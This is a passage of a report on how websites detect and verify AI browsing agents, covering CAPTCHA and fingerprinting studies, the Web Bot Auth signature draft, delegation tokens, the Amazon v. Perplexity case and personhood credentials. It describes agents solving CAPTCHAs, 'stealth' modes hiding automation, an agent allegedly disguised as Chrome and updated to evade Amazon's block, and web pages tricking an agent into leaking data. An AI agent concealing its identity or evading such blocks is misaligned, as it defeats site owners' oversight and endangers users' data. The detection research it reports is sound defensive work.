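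OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, got into all nine sites. So did Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, when it used Sonnet 4.5. Prosopo's CAPTCHA was the hardest barrier, and three agents (Browser Use, Crawl4AI and Skyvern) never passed it. But failing a CAPTCHA doesn't always mean an agent can't solve it. Claude for Chrome refused 20 times to attempt Prosopo's puzzle, and the researchers report that Claude models cited safety rules against getting around such checks. The models in this test are now old, so current agents probably do better.

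A solved CAPTCHA is therefore weak evidence of a person. If people solve a certain puzzle 90% of the time and agents solve it 60% of the time, a person is only 1.5 times as likely as an agent to solve it, while an agent is four times as likely as a person to fail. Many sites now rely less on puzzles and assess the visitor's device and behaviour in the background.

### Telling agents from people

An agent that gets past every barrier can still leave a recognisable fingerprint. Fayolle and colleagues took 1,370 visits by people, agents and older automation tools, and trained a classifier on 80% of them. They then had it name the source of each remaining visit:

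| Evidence the classifier used | Visits it named correctly |
|---|---|
| TLS greeting | 45% |
| Network address | 60% |
| TLS greeting and network address | 81% |
| Headers and browser traits | 93% |
| All of these | 99% |

Cloud agents were the easiest to recognise. For example, ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1,280 by 960 pixels, and Skyvern always reported 32 processor cores. Agents on the researchers' own laptops were harder to recognise because they shared a network address with the human visitors and often had the same TLS greeting. The classifier could separate them only by their headers and browser traits. Some agents have a "stealth" setting meant to hide automation, but it often made them easier to recognise by introducing contradictions between traits.

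The human sample is the weak part of this experiment. All 40 human visits came from the researchers themselves, using Chrome and Firefox on two Linux laptops. Each test run therefore included only about eight human visits, none of them from a phone or a Windows computer.

Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, looked at mouse, scroll and typing events instead. Many bot detectors have only two labels, "human" and "bot", and the researchers wanted to know where agents would end up. They trained four types of classifier on recordings of people and on simulated bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome:

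| Type of classifier | Agent sessions it labelled "human" |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| Transformer | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% |

The researchers then added an "agent" label and included agent sessions in the training data. Three types of classifier, each trained ten times, made no errors about agents in any run. The new training data probably matters as much as the new label, because the original classifiers had no examples of agents to learn from. The researchers accept that a two-label detector could learn to count agents as bots, but a site using it couldn't treat agents and bots differently.

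How often the mouse moved and how much the length of clicks varied were enough to identify every agent. The researchers had expected agents to stand out by their rhythm of pausing, thinking and acting, but they could drop all four measurements of that rhythm without missing any agents. Claude controlled the browser through an automation program called Playwright, whose clicks lasted less than 2 milliseconds and came with hardly any mouse movement. The people held each click for about 110 milliseconds on average.

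So the classifiers detected Playwright rather than a language model's decisions. A fixed-script bot that uses Playwright should leave much the same trace, but this study couldn't test that because its bots were just numbers drawn from assumed distributions. An agent that controls the browser in some other way may not leave the trace.

The people and agents in the study also did different things. The people solved CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while the agents filled in forms, read Wikipedia and logged in to sites. When the researchers removed measurements that depend on the task, such as typing speed, the classifiers still caught every agent. But the data also came from different recording systems. The researchers recorded the agents' events directly but had to reconstruct people's clicks from a public dataset, which could explain some of the difference in click lengths and mouse movement.

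### Identifying the agent or its model

An investigator who knew which agent made a visit would know which company might have logs of it. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran six agents 30 times each on a seven-page test site and compared them with 30 human participants and three conventional crawlers.

A classifier identified the visitor 77% of the time from the TLS greeting, 82% from the headers and 86% from the timing of requests. With mouse, scroll and typing events, which the crawlers don't produce, it identified all the people and agents correctly. These events helped most with the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had almost identical TLS greetings and headers. The classifier never recognised Google's Gemini agent from the TLS greeting alone or the headers alone.

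Some of the behaviour that separated the agents was specific to this test site. Four of the six skipped the last page in all 30 runs, and only two clicked a button that appeared when the pointer moved over a panel. The classifier's data included which pages each visitor had opened, so it could use the skipped page as a clue. That clue has no equivalent on a council's complaint form. Other differences are more likely to show up on other sites. Skyvern, for example, filled in text fields without producing any key presses.

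Identification also takes time. After three requests, the classifier's F1 score was only a little over 60%. F1 combines the share of a source's visits that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that source.

In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues tried to identify the language model behind an agent. They gave 14 models the same browsing software and had them answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. A script on each page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and their timing. The average F1 score was between 73% and 79% on each of the four sets of tasks, and the most easily identified model reached 96%. Guessing would score about 7%. The pauses between actions were the most useful clue.

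These results depended heavily on the browsing software. When the researchers trained a classifier on agents using one program and tested it on agents using another, the score fell almost to chance. Training on both programs brought it back to between 74% and 81%. The classifier also needed a fairly long visit. Its average score was 27% after 10 recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

Models missing from the training data were harder still. The researchers tested whether a classifier could at least tell that a model was unfamiliar, and it usually did somewhat better than chance. But when they left out the model that had been easiest to identify when it was in the training data, the classifier did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks.

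The study assumes that the site has established that the visitor is an agent. It focuses mainly on security, because a hostile website that recognises a visiting model could choose an attack known to work on it. For attribution, the model's name is less useful than the agent's, because many companies can build agents on the same model, and the model's name doesn't show whose instructions the agent was following.

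### Testing for a language model instead of a person

Some sites welcome AI agents but don't want simple scripts flooding them with junk. For these sites, Xu and Li (2026) propose a kind of reversed CAPTCHA in *Proof-of-Agentness*. It looks for evidence that a language model is taking part in the visit:

1. The site fills a story template with randomly chosen names and values, producing a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words.
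2. It asks a question about the report and calculates the right answer from the same values.
3. The visitor receives only the report and the question, and has to work out the answer from the text.

Eight language models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly, or 96.5%, typically in 1 to 6 seconds. Two simple scripts that matched keywords and sentence patterns scored 21% and 4%. A model was therefore about five times as likely as the better script to answer a question correctly. If a site asked three questions and the results were independent, a model would get all three right about 90% of the time, and the better script less than 1%. A script written for this particular test might do much better, especially if its author had collected enough reports to work out the templates.

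A person can also pass by reading the report or pasting it into a chatbot, so a correct answer is no evidence against a human visitor. It also doesn't show who or what controls the rest of the visit. Xu and Li point out that someone could use a model to pass the check and then let a script take over.

The researchers also tested whether a site could recognise agents without asking visitors anything. Twelve people shopped on a test site using their own devices, and the researchers ran six types of bot and three types of agent on the same tasks, making 720 visits in all. They tested four classifiers on people and shopping tasks that were not in the training data, a harder and more realistic test than the other studies used. Average accuracy was 95.8%.

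In every mistake, a classifier confused a bot with an agent. One classifier labelled 46 of the 360 bot visits as agents, and another labelled 47. Some bots and agents in this study used the same automation software, so these errors support the suspicion that such classifiers partly detect the software rather than the model. No classifier mistook a person for software, but the test included only 24 human visits, made by four people.

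### Fake and real agents on commercial sites

Outside the laboratory, researchers aren't told what each visitor is, and some visitors lie about it. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports data from Cequence, which sells protection against bots.

In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits whose headers named a popular consumer AI agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and produced errors. They came from criminals testing stolen usernames and passwords, and they outnumbered the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week by about three to two. An agent's name in a header is therefore poor evidence of who sent the request, unless a cryptographic signature backs it up.

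The other main case involved a real agent that looked like a person. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, a new stream of traffic appeared on a telecom company's sites. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, read bills and put devices in shopping carts. Each presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

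A browser update revealed that a single company was running the browsers in the new stream. The telecom company's customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, because people's computers update at different times. In the new stream, the share using it rose from almost nothing to about 98% in around 48 hours. Thousands of unconnected people are very unlikely to update that closely together, but a company that runs all the browsers can update them at once.

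The telecom company could see this pattern only because it had thousands of visits to compare, so a council looking at one complaint couldn't use it. It also wouldn't help detect agents in residents' own browsers, since those browsers update on the residents' schedules. The pattern doesn't show who decided on each action. The company let the traffic continue and monitored it.

Cequence also found that many harmful visits didn't look automated. At one consumer brand, it blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days. About 82% of that traffic scored too low to trigger ordinary bot detection, so Cequence relied on what the visitors did on the site. A visitor who only tries to sign in and always fails is probably an attacker, whether a person or software is in control.

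Most genuine agents did nothing so suspicious. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% involved reading pages or comparing products. In the other 15%, agents booked, bought, signed in or managed an account. Cequence advises sites to save their extra checks for these riskier actions.

These figures come from a vendor, and they support the case for the kind of product it sells. Pogorelec doesn't explain how Cequence confirmed which visits came from genuine agents. The update pattern is still persuasive, because it is hard to explain any other way.

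### Why laboratory accuracy may not carry over

The experiments had too few human visitors to show how often a detector would wrongly flag people as software. Kang and colleagues' classifier correctly classified all 30 human participants, who each used a laptop belonging to the researchers. But a detector that wrongly flags 9.5% of people would have a 5% chance of getting all 30 right.

If agents made 100 of 10,000 visits to the council's form and such a detector caught all of them, it would flag about 1,040 visits, and only 100 of those flags would be correct. The actual false positive rate may be far lower, but a test on 30 people is too small to establish that.

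Fingerprints also change. Fayolle and colleagues could identify ChatGPT Agent from its TLS greeting alone, but Kang and colleagues tested a later version and found that its greeting closely resembled those of Claude and Gemini. The two teams may also have run the agent differently. Either way, a detector that relied on the earlier fingerprint could have missed the later agent. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably during their four-month study, and Kang and colleagues didn't test their classifier on later versions of the agents.

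The network used for an experiment can affect the results too. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, one of Cloudflare's tools let simple scripts through even though their headers identified them as automated. The researchers think the tool allowed the visits because they came from a university network with a good reputation. It might have blocked the same scripts if they had run from a data centre.

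Agents that run inside the user's own browser are the hardest to detect. If the resident uses a browser extension to send the complaint, the network address, the TLS greeting and the login cookies are all the resident's. Fayolle and colleagues did separate Claude for Chrome from people on the same laptops, but they compared only two laptops. A council would have to distinguish the agent's effect on the browser from the ordinary differences between thousands of residents' devices.

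A resident might also share the work with the agent during a single visit. For example, the resident could log in, ask the agent to fill in the form, correct one date and press "submit". Each visit in these experiments was supposed to have a single source, so the results don't show how a detector would label a mixed one. A label for the whole visit could hide the most useful detail, which is whether the resident or the agent pressed "submit".

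### People who browse with assistive tools

When the technical traits all belong to the resident, a site has to rely on behaviour, and it may then mistake disabled people for agents. Someone who uses a screen reader usually moves around a page with the keyboard and may never touch a mouse. Voice control software can click a button with no pointer movement beforehand, and dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once. In the experiments, agents could be detected because they lacked certain mouse movements and key presses, and these visits may lack them too.

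None of the studies measured how often detectors flag people who use assistive tools. A low average false positive rate could easily hide a high rate among these people. Suppose 200 of 10,000 human visitors use such tools, and a detector wrongly flags half of them and nobody else. The overall false positive rate is only 1%, but if the council blocks every flagged visit, the council shuts out half of the people who depend on these tools.

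Making pages harder for software to read would also harm these visitors. Screen readers use the *accessibility tree*, the browser's structured description of a page's headings, buttons and text boxes. Kang and colleagues note that some agents, including Microsoft's AutoGen, read pages through the same tree. If the council removed the labels from its form to confuse agents, a blind resident's screen reader could no longer announce what each box was for.

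CAPTCHAs are a poor alternative because someone who can't see a picture puzzle can't solve it. Fayolle and colleagues warn that stacking several CAPTCHAs makes a site much harder to use for legitimate visitors in general, and they cite earlier research that raised accessibility concerns even about checks that run in the background.

An agent can be an assistive tool. A resident who can't fill in a council's complaint form because of poor eyesight or a tremor might dictate the complaint and ask an agent to enter it. A detector that reported software in control would be right, but the resident would still have decided to complain and chosen what to say.

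## Verifying agents that identify themselves

Some operators want websites to recognise their agents, which spares the sites from guessing based on screen sizes and mouse movements. The traditional method is to put the agent's name in the user-agent header, where browsers put theirs. But anyone can send the same name. Criminals did this when they posed as a popular AI agent to test stolen passwords. Websites also use the header to decide how to display pages, so an agent that runs Chrome may need to identify itself as Chrome.

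Operators can also publish a list of the IP addresses their agents use. An address is harder to fake than a name, but *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains why such lists are unreliable. Many operators rent addresses from a cloud company, and little connects a rented address to the operator currently using it. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is slow and expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from previous use. *Web Bot Auth* (2026), by Prosopo, a company that sells bot detection, adds that a site relying on an outdated list can block a legitimate partner without anyone noticing.

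### How Web Bot Auth works

Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, are writing a standard, known as Web Bot Auth, that uses a signature instead. It uses the same kind of key pair as a signed origin record. The operator signs each request with a private key and publishes the matching public key in a *key directory*, a small file at a fixed address on its own website.

The software developer Simon Willison captured a signed request from OpenAI's ChatGPT agent in August 2025. Its main parts were:

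| Part of the request | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent header | Chrome | The browser the agent presented |
| Signature-Agent header | chatgpt.com | Where to find OpenAI's public keys |
| Signed parts | Host, method, path and Signature-Agent | The website, the type of request, the page and the line above |
| Creation time | 1754340838 | 4 August 2025, 20:53:58 UTC, counted in seconds since 1970 |
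| Expiry time | 1754344438 | Exactly one hour later |
| Key identifier | Begins "otMqcjr1" | A short code that shows which public key to use |
| Nonce | A random string | Lets the server notice if someone sends the same request again |
| Purpose tag | web-bot-auth | Marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature |
| Signature | A long code | The result of signing everything above except the user-agent header |

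This request used an older format for the Signature-Agent header. The September 2026 draft requires a label that connects the header to a particular signature, but servers may still accept the older form.

To check the request, a server takes four steps:

1. It fetches the key directory from the address in the Signature-Agent header, unless it already has a recent copy.
2. It finds the public key that matches the key identifier.
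3. It reassembles the signed parts from the request that arrived and tests the signature against them.
4. It checks the purpose tag and the expiry time.

If someone had changed the path on the way, the reassembled text would differ from what OpenAI signed, and the third step would fail. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* includes a copy of OpenAI's directory, which lists a key with the same identifier as the one in Willison's request. That key was due to expire on 8 August 2025, four days after the request. An operator can replace a key without losing its identity, because websites recognise the operator by its directory's address, not by the key.

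The server must check that the key belongs to the address named in the request. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key on their own website, wait for the server to store it, and then use it to sign a request that names chatgpt.com. The server would find the key among those it had stored and attribute the request to OpenAI.

### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at a particular address signed specific parts of a request to a particular host, and that the signature has not expired. It doesn't fully prove who sent the request, because anyone who obtains a copy can resend it before the signature expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. A server can use the nonce to reject repeats, but only if it records the nonces it has seen.

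A signature doesn't protect the unsigned parts of a request. At a minimum, the draft requires the signature to cover the host and the Signature-Agent header, along with settings such as the expiry time. Someone who copied a request signed that way could attach its signature to a request for any other page on the same site. The text that a visitor types into a form usually travels in the body of the request, which the signature covers only if the agent adds a hash of it, and the draft doesn't require one. So the signature might let the council prove that a certain operator's key signed a request to submit the bin complaint, but not which words the complaint contained.

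Another weakness is that the draft provides no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but a website that keeps its copy of the directory for a day may go on accepting the stolen key for that long.

Even if the key is safe and the signature covers the whole request, the council doesn't know who the principal is. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, notes that one key can be used for a company's own crawler or for a service acting for thousands of unrelated people. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individuals, because websites could then track those people. The working group's charter also excludes authenticating the user behind an agent.

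The signature doesn't reveal the agent's instructions either. It also doesn't show that a language model chose the action, because a fixed-script crawler can sign its requests in the same way. If a service lets users take over its cloud browser, the requests may carry the signature while a person is clicking.

The council also has to decide whether the visit is welcome. Prosopo gives the example of a correctly identified agent that copies a shop's whole catalogue at a rate nobody agreed to. Anyone can set up a directory, so a valid signature from an unfamiliar address is no evidence that its owner is honest. But the signature lets the council recognise the same operator next time, limit the operator's requests, and know whom to ask for logs.

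The council can learn almost nothing from an unsigned request about whether a person or an agent sent it, because people's browsers don't normally sign requests and neither do many agents. The draft distinguishes an invalid signature from one that the server couldn't check, for example because the operator's directory was offline. When the server couldn't check the signature, Meunier and Major recommend that the site use the other evidence it would have used anyway.

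### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* says the browser signs its requests with Web Bot Auth. Google's user-triggered agents identify themselves as Google-Agent, but only a subset of their requests carry a signature, according to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Google added Google-Agent to its documentation in March 2026 and in May published instructions for checking signatures, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Search Engine Journal quotes Google's advice to keep checking IP addresses and user-agent names as well.

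Signing is easier for an agent in the cloud, because the private key can stay on the operator's servers. An agent in the resident's browser would need either a key stored on the resident's computer, where the resident could copy it, or a way to request each signature from the operator. Agents that run in the resident's browser are also the hardest to detect from their fingerprints.

Google says that major bot-detection services, content delivery networks and firewalls support the protocol, though that doesn't show how many of their customers use it. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent as verified and labels its access "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. That label is useful evidence about who decided on a visit, but it comes from Cloudflare's directory, not the signature.

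A website can also run the check itself. SeatGeek, a ticket seller, wrote its own software for this and found mistakes by comparing its results with those of Cloudflare's reference program. One mistake involved the path, which must exclude everything after the question mark in a page's address. A small council would probably leave such details to the company that hosts or protects its website.

The general rules for signing web messages became a standard in February 2024. Web Bot Auth, which adapts them for automated visitors, is still a draft. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is developing it. The September 2026 version expires on 5 March 2027, and the details may change before then.

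### Connecting an agent to its principal

Two research proposals would supply information that Web Bot Auth leaves out. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. The identifier would give access to information about that instance, such as its safety certifications, whom to investigate after an incident, and whom to contact to shut it down. They consider IDs most worthwhile where an AI system could have a large effect, for example when it makes payments or contacts people.

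If the bin complaint carried such an ID, the council could ask the operator about that session instead of describing the request and hoping the operator could find it. The ID wouldn't have to name the resident publicly. It would help only if the operator kept records and was willing or obliged to answer.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to connect the agent to both its principal and its permissions. It builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the systems behind "sign in with" buttons and the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. The proposal uses three tokens:

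- a user token, which identifies the principal
- an agent token, which identifies the agent and describes it
- a delegation token, which links the other two, lists what the agent may do and says when the permission ends

South and colleagues also suggest software that turns instructions in ordinary language into precise permissions that a computer can enforce and a person can inspect.

A narrow delegation token reveals more about who made a decision than a broad one does. If a resident's token lets an agent "file complaints about household services until 31 December", it covers both complaints the resident requested and complaints that were the agent's idea. If it lets the agent submit only one particular text to one council, the resident almost certainly decided on that complaint, or at least approved it. Narrower permissions take more of the resident's time, however, and can lead them to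 approve requests without checking them.

Delegation can also reduce privacy. The resident's name is already on the complaint, so a token that includes it reveals nothing new to the council. But a person who sends an agent to read the news may not want every newspaper to know who they are.

Companies have built some of the tools needed to verify agents. Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID in May 2025, which gives agents their own identities in a company's user directory. Delegation is easier to handle within a company than across the open web, because one organisation controls both the employee's account and the agent's rules. TinyFish reported in mid-2026 that NIST, the US standards agency, was still reviewing comments for its project on agent identity and authorisation. Payment companies are further ahead because they need proof of what a customer allowed an agent to buy.

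Web Bot Auth can record that several pieces of software took part in a request, but not that one authorised another. Meunier and Major give an example in which a woman's agent uses a separate company's remote browser. The agent and the browser both sign the request, and the browser's signature also covers the agent's. These signatures show the website's operator that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. The woman herself doesn't sign the request. The draft leaves delegation for a separate document.

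### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon is suing the AI company Perplexity over whether an agent working in a user's account has to identify itself. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome and ignoring repeated requests to identify the agent. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon blocked the agent on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the block.

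The name "Chrome" is weak evidence of deception by itself, since ChatGPT agent's request had it too, though with OpenAI's signature. The allegation that Perplexity changed Comet to get around a block is more serious.

Amazon argues that it needs to know when an agent is shopping so it can monitor the agent and protect customers' data. Kaba cites reports that malicious web pages could trick Comet into exposing private information. Amazon also says that agents may miss the best price or delivery option, and that it had to spend money tracing Comet's activity. It later argued, in a request for a rehearing reported by MLex (2026), that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' unintended actions.

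Perplexity said Amazon's demand was bullying and a threat to user choice, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Its main legal argument is that the customer is the one using Amazon's website, and the Assistant is only the customer's tool. A commentator in IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* similarly argues that the agent bypasses no barrier if the account holder has already logged in and given it access. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the browser maker Mozilla supported Perplexity in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026).

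A district court sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order eight days later and overturned it on 4 August. The judges considered the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Both laws apply to people who access a computer without permission, so the court first had to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers.

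Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains how the technical design affected the ruling. Perplexity's Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. On those facts, the court found that the user, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges' description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person".

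The court ruled only on Amazon's chances under the two hacking laws, not on whether an agent must identify itself. It said the result might differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one whose company's servers contacted Amazon directly. A cloud browser therefore has less protection from this ruling than Comet does. The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which require agents to identify themselves.

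The ruling also doesn't show who decided on a purchase. The court attributed access to the user because the user had set the Assistant to work from their own computer. If the user had asked for "something nice for the kitchen" and the Assistant had picked a kettle, a court could use the same reasoning to attribute the access to Amazon to the user, even though software chose the kettle.

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with its own servers' activity. If Amazon could show that those servers contacted its store directly, the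 August ruling would lose much of its factual basis.

Amazon had just blocked another agent, Meta's Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part.

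An operator might avoid identifying its agent because once Amazon knows that an agent is visiting, it can refuse to serve it, even if the customer chose that agent. Amazon has a reasonable security argument for wanting to know, but the appeals court found its evidence of harm weak, and the company also has a commercial interest in keeping customers on pages that it personalises. A law could require agents to identify themselves and also limit a shop's right to turn them away.

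### Who controls access

Amazon can decide for itself which agents to admit, but smaller sites may leave that to the company that handles their traffic. One objection to Web Bot Auth is that a few infrastructure companies could control which agents can use much of the web. Cloudflare employs one of the draft's authors, supplies bot protection and publishes a directory of verified bots. Google employs the other author and runs its own agents. TinyFish mentions a network provider that, from 15 September 2026, would by default block agents from pages with ads on newly added websites.

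The draft's partial reply is that an operator doesn't have to register with anyone before signing, and any website can check the signature without permission from Cloudflare or Google. Signing is also much cheaper than buying dedicated IP addresses, which should help small operators. Each website can still decide how to treat signed and unsigned requests.

This answers the objection about identification better than the one about access. A new operator can prove that it controls its own address, but a website has no reason to trust that address. By design, the draft doesn't specify how an operator should earn trust, so many sites will probably use their existing provider's list of trusted operators. If a few providers' lists covered most websites, an operator missing from them could have a valid signature and still be refused access.

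Competing lists would reduce that power, especially if website owners could easily switch between them or add exceptions. Default settings matter too, because many owners never change them. A provider that blocked every unsigned visit would shut out ordinary people along with unidentified agents, because people's browsers don't sign requests either.

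## Verifying that a person stands behind an account

A signed request names the company that runs an agent, but not the person using it. Many websites check the account instead, usually when someone opens it. If residents had to register before using the council's complaint form, the council could ask for a phone number, a passport or a newer kind of proof that each account belongs to a real person. This would make it harder for one person or program to send a thousand complaints, each under a different name, but it wouldn't show who wrote the bin complaint.

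### Phone numbers, devices, documents and wallets

The table starts with the checks that one person can most easily pass many times:

| Check | What it tests | What the website learns | What a cheat needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number or payment card | Someone can receive a code at the number, or the card is valid | An identifier that other sites may hold too | A virtual number or card for each account |
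| Device attestation | The app runs on a genuine, unmodified device | Facts about the device | Real devices, which anyone can buy |
| Identity document and live face check | The document looks real and the face matches it | Name, date of birth and images | A stolen or forged document and a deepfake, or a paid accomplice |
| Government digital wallet | An official issuer signed the details | The details the user agrees to share | Another person's wallet, or one obtained by fraud |
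| Personhood credential | The holder enrolled with an issuer that allows one credential each | A pseudonym that works only on that site | Another enrolled person for each extra credential |

Phone and card checks are weak because software can obtain virtual numbers and cards in bulk. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. The range is too wide to give a price per account, but it shows that people can buy fake accounts. Card checks also shut out people without a card.

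In device attestation, a phone signs a statement about its own condition using a secret key that the manufacturer put in a protected part of the phone. This makes it hard to simulate 10,000 phones on a server. But attestation checks the hardware, not who is using it, so an agent operating a real phone passes.

Checking an identity document against a live face is harder to cheat, though less so than it used to be. Some checks ask the applicant to turn their head or raise their eyes, to rule out a recording, but AI avatars can increasingly do this on request. Fraudsters can also buy photos of real people holding up their own passports. The strength of the check also depends heavily on the document. Many passports have a chip with signed data that a phone can read, while an American driving licence often reaches the website only as a photo or video of the card. If the website only needs to know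 whether a person is behind the account, the check also collects far more information than necessary.

Government wallets can reduce that exposure, because the issuer's signature replaces the photo of the card and the user can share one detail without the rest. EU law requires every member state to offer one by the end of 2026. But official digital identity isn't necessarily private. Adler and colleagues point out that Estonia's national card, which lets people sign contracts online, was not designed to hide which cardholder is acting.

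### One credential per person, a different pseudonym on each site

A *personhood credential* is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, without revealing which one. It relies on AI being unable to pass as a person in the physical world or break well-made cryptography. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, with expiry or repeat checks to limit theft and transfer. They also require that the holder appear under a separate pseudonym on each website, so that nobody can link the holder's visits to different websites, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

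To enforce the first requirement, an issuer has to recognise people who have enrolled before. It can use official documents, a body measurement such as an iris scan, or a "web of trust" in which existing members vouch for new ones. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists but poor evidence that they haven't already enrolled, since a person with two separate circles of friends might get two credentials.

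The requirements seem to conflict, because counting people normally means keeping track of them. Suppose the council wants to allow one account per person:

1. At enrolment, the resident's phone creates a private key and a matching public key. The issuer checks the resident and adds the public key to a list. The private key stays on the phone.
2. When the resident registers with the council, the phone puts the private key and the council's web address through a one-way function. The result, called a *nullifier*, is the resident's pseudonym there.
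3. The phone sends the nullifier with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the council that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement is that the sender holds a private key matching some public key on the list, and made the nullifier from it.
4. The council checks the proof and looks for the nullifier among its existing accounts.

The same key and address always give the same nullifier, so the council would notice a second registration. A newspaper's address gives an unrelated nullifier, so the council and the newspaper can't match their records. Without the proof, the resident would have to show the public key, which every website could track, or send only a nullifier, which could be made up.

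### How a proof can hide the key

Someone can prove that they hold a private key without revealing it. In an example with small numbers, the private key is 7 and the public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ (128) is divided by 23.

1. The phone picks a random number, say 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
2. The council's server replies with a random challenge, say 4.
3. The phone calculates 3 + 4 × 7 = 31 and sends 9, the remainder after division by 11. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so 2⁹ and 2³¹ count as equal.)
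4. The server checks that 2⁹ and 8 × 13⁴ leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 6.

The random 3 hides the 7 in the phone's answer. A person without the key can prepare an answer to only one challenge in advance, so cheating works 1 time in 11 here. Real systems use numbers so large that neither cheating this way nor working backwards from the public key is feasible.

This exchange still reveals which public key is involved. To hide that, the phone can go through the steps for every key on the list at once. The server sends a single challenge, and the phone splits it into parts that add up to it, one for each key. The phone can choose all but one of the parts beforehand and fake those answers. The challenge then determines the last part, which the phone can answer only with a real private key. The server receives a complete set of valid answers and can't tell which one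 is real. This proof would be enormous for a list of millions, so large systems use more compact methods.

The mathematics protects only the credential. The council and the newspaper can still connect the accounts if the resident gives both the same email address or visits both with a distinctive browser.

### How many accounts one person can get

Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one because a single issuer would have too much power and could lock people out. But having several issuers lets each person hold several credentials. A person can open at most as many accounts on a site as the number of issuers it accepts multiplied by the number of accounts it allows per credential. If a forum accepts four issuers and allows three accounts per credential, each person can open up to 12 accounts, so someone who wants 10,000 accounts needs at least 834 people.

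That is a bigger obstacle than having to buy 10,000 virtual phone numbers. It also makes bans more effective, because a banned person can't come back by opening a new email account. Credentials seem especially useful for public consultations. In 2017, bots generated nearly 18 million comments on the US government's plan to repeal its net neutrality rules. If a council asked residents about fortnightly bin collections, a credential would let it count people instead of messages, although it would need a separate check that they lived in the area.

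### World ID

The largest system of this kind is World ID, from a company that OpenAI head Sam Altman co-founded. Its best-known feature, a device called the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they haven't enrolled before.

About 17.9 million people, including roughly 1.1 million in North America, had signed up for World by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). World's Apple App Store listing now gives more than 18 million "verified humans". The system has grown quickly from 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, but it still covers about one person in 450 worldwide. A user without a World ID is therefore no more likely to be software than anyone else.

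The meaning of a World ID also depends on how the user was verified. Users can verify themselves with a selfie, a government document or an Orb scan, and each website chooses which it requires. Only the Orb scan includes the full check against earlier enrolments, so a recipient who sees that an account is "verified" should find out which method was used.

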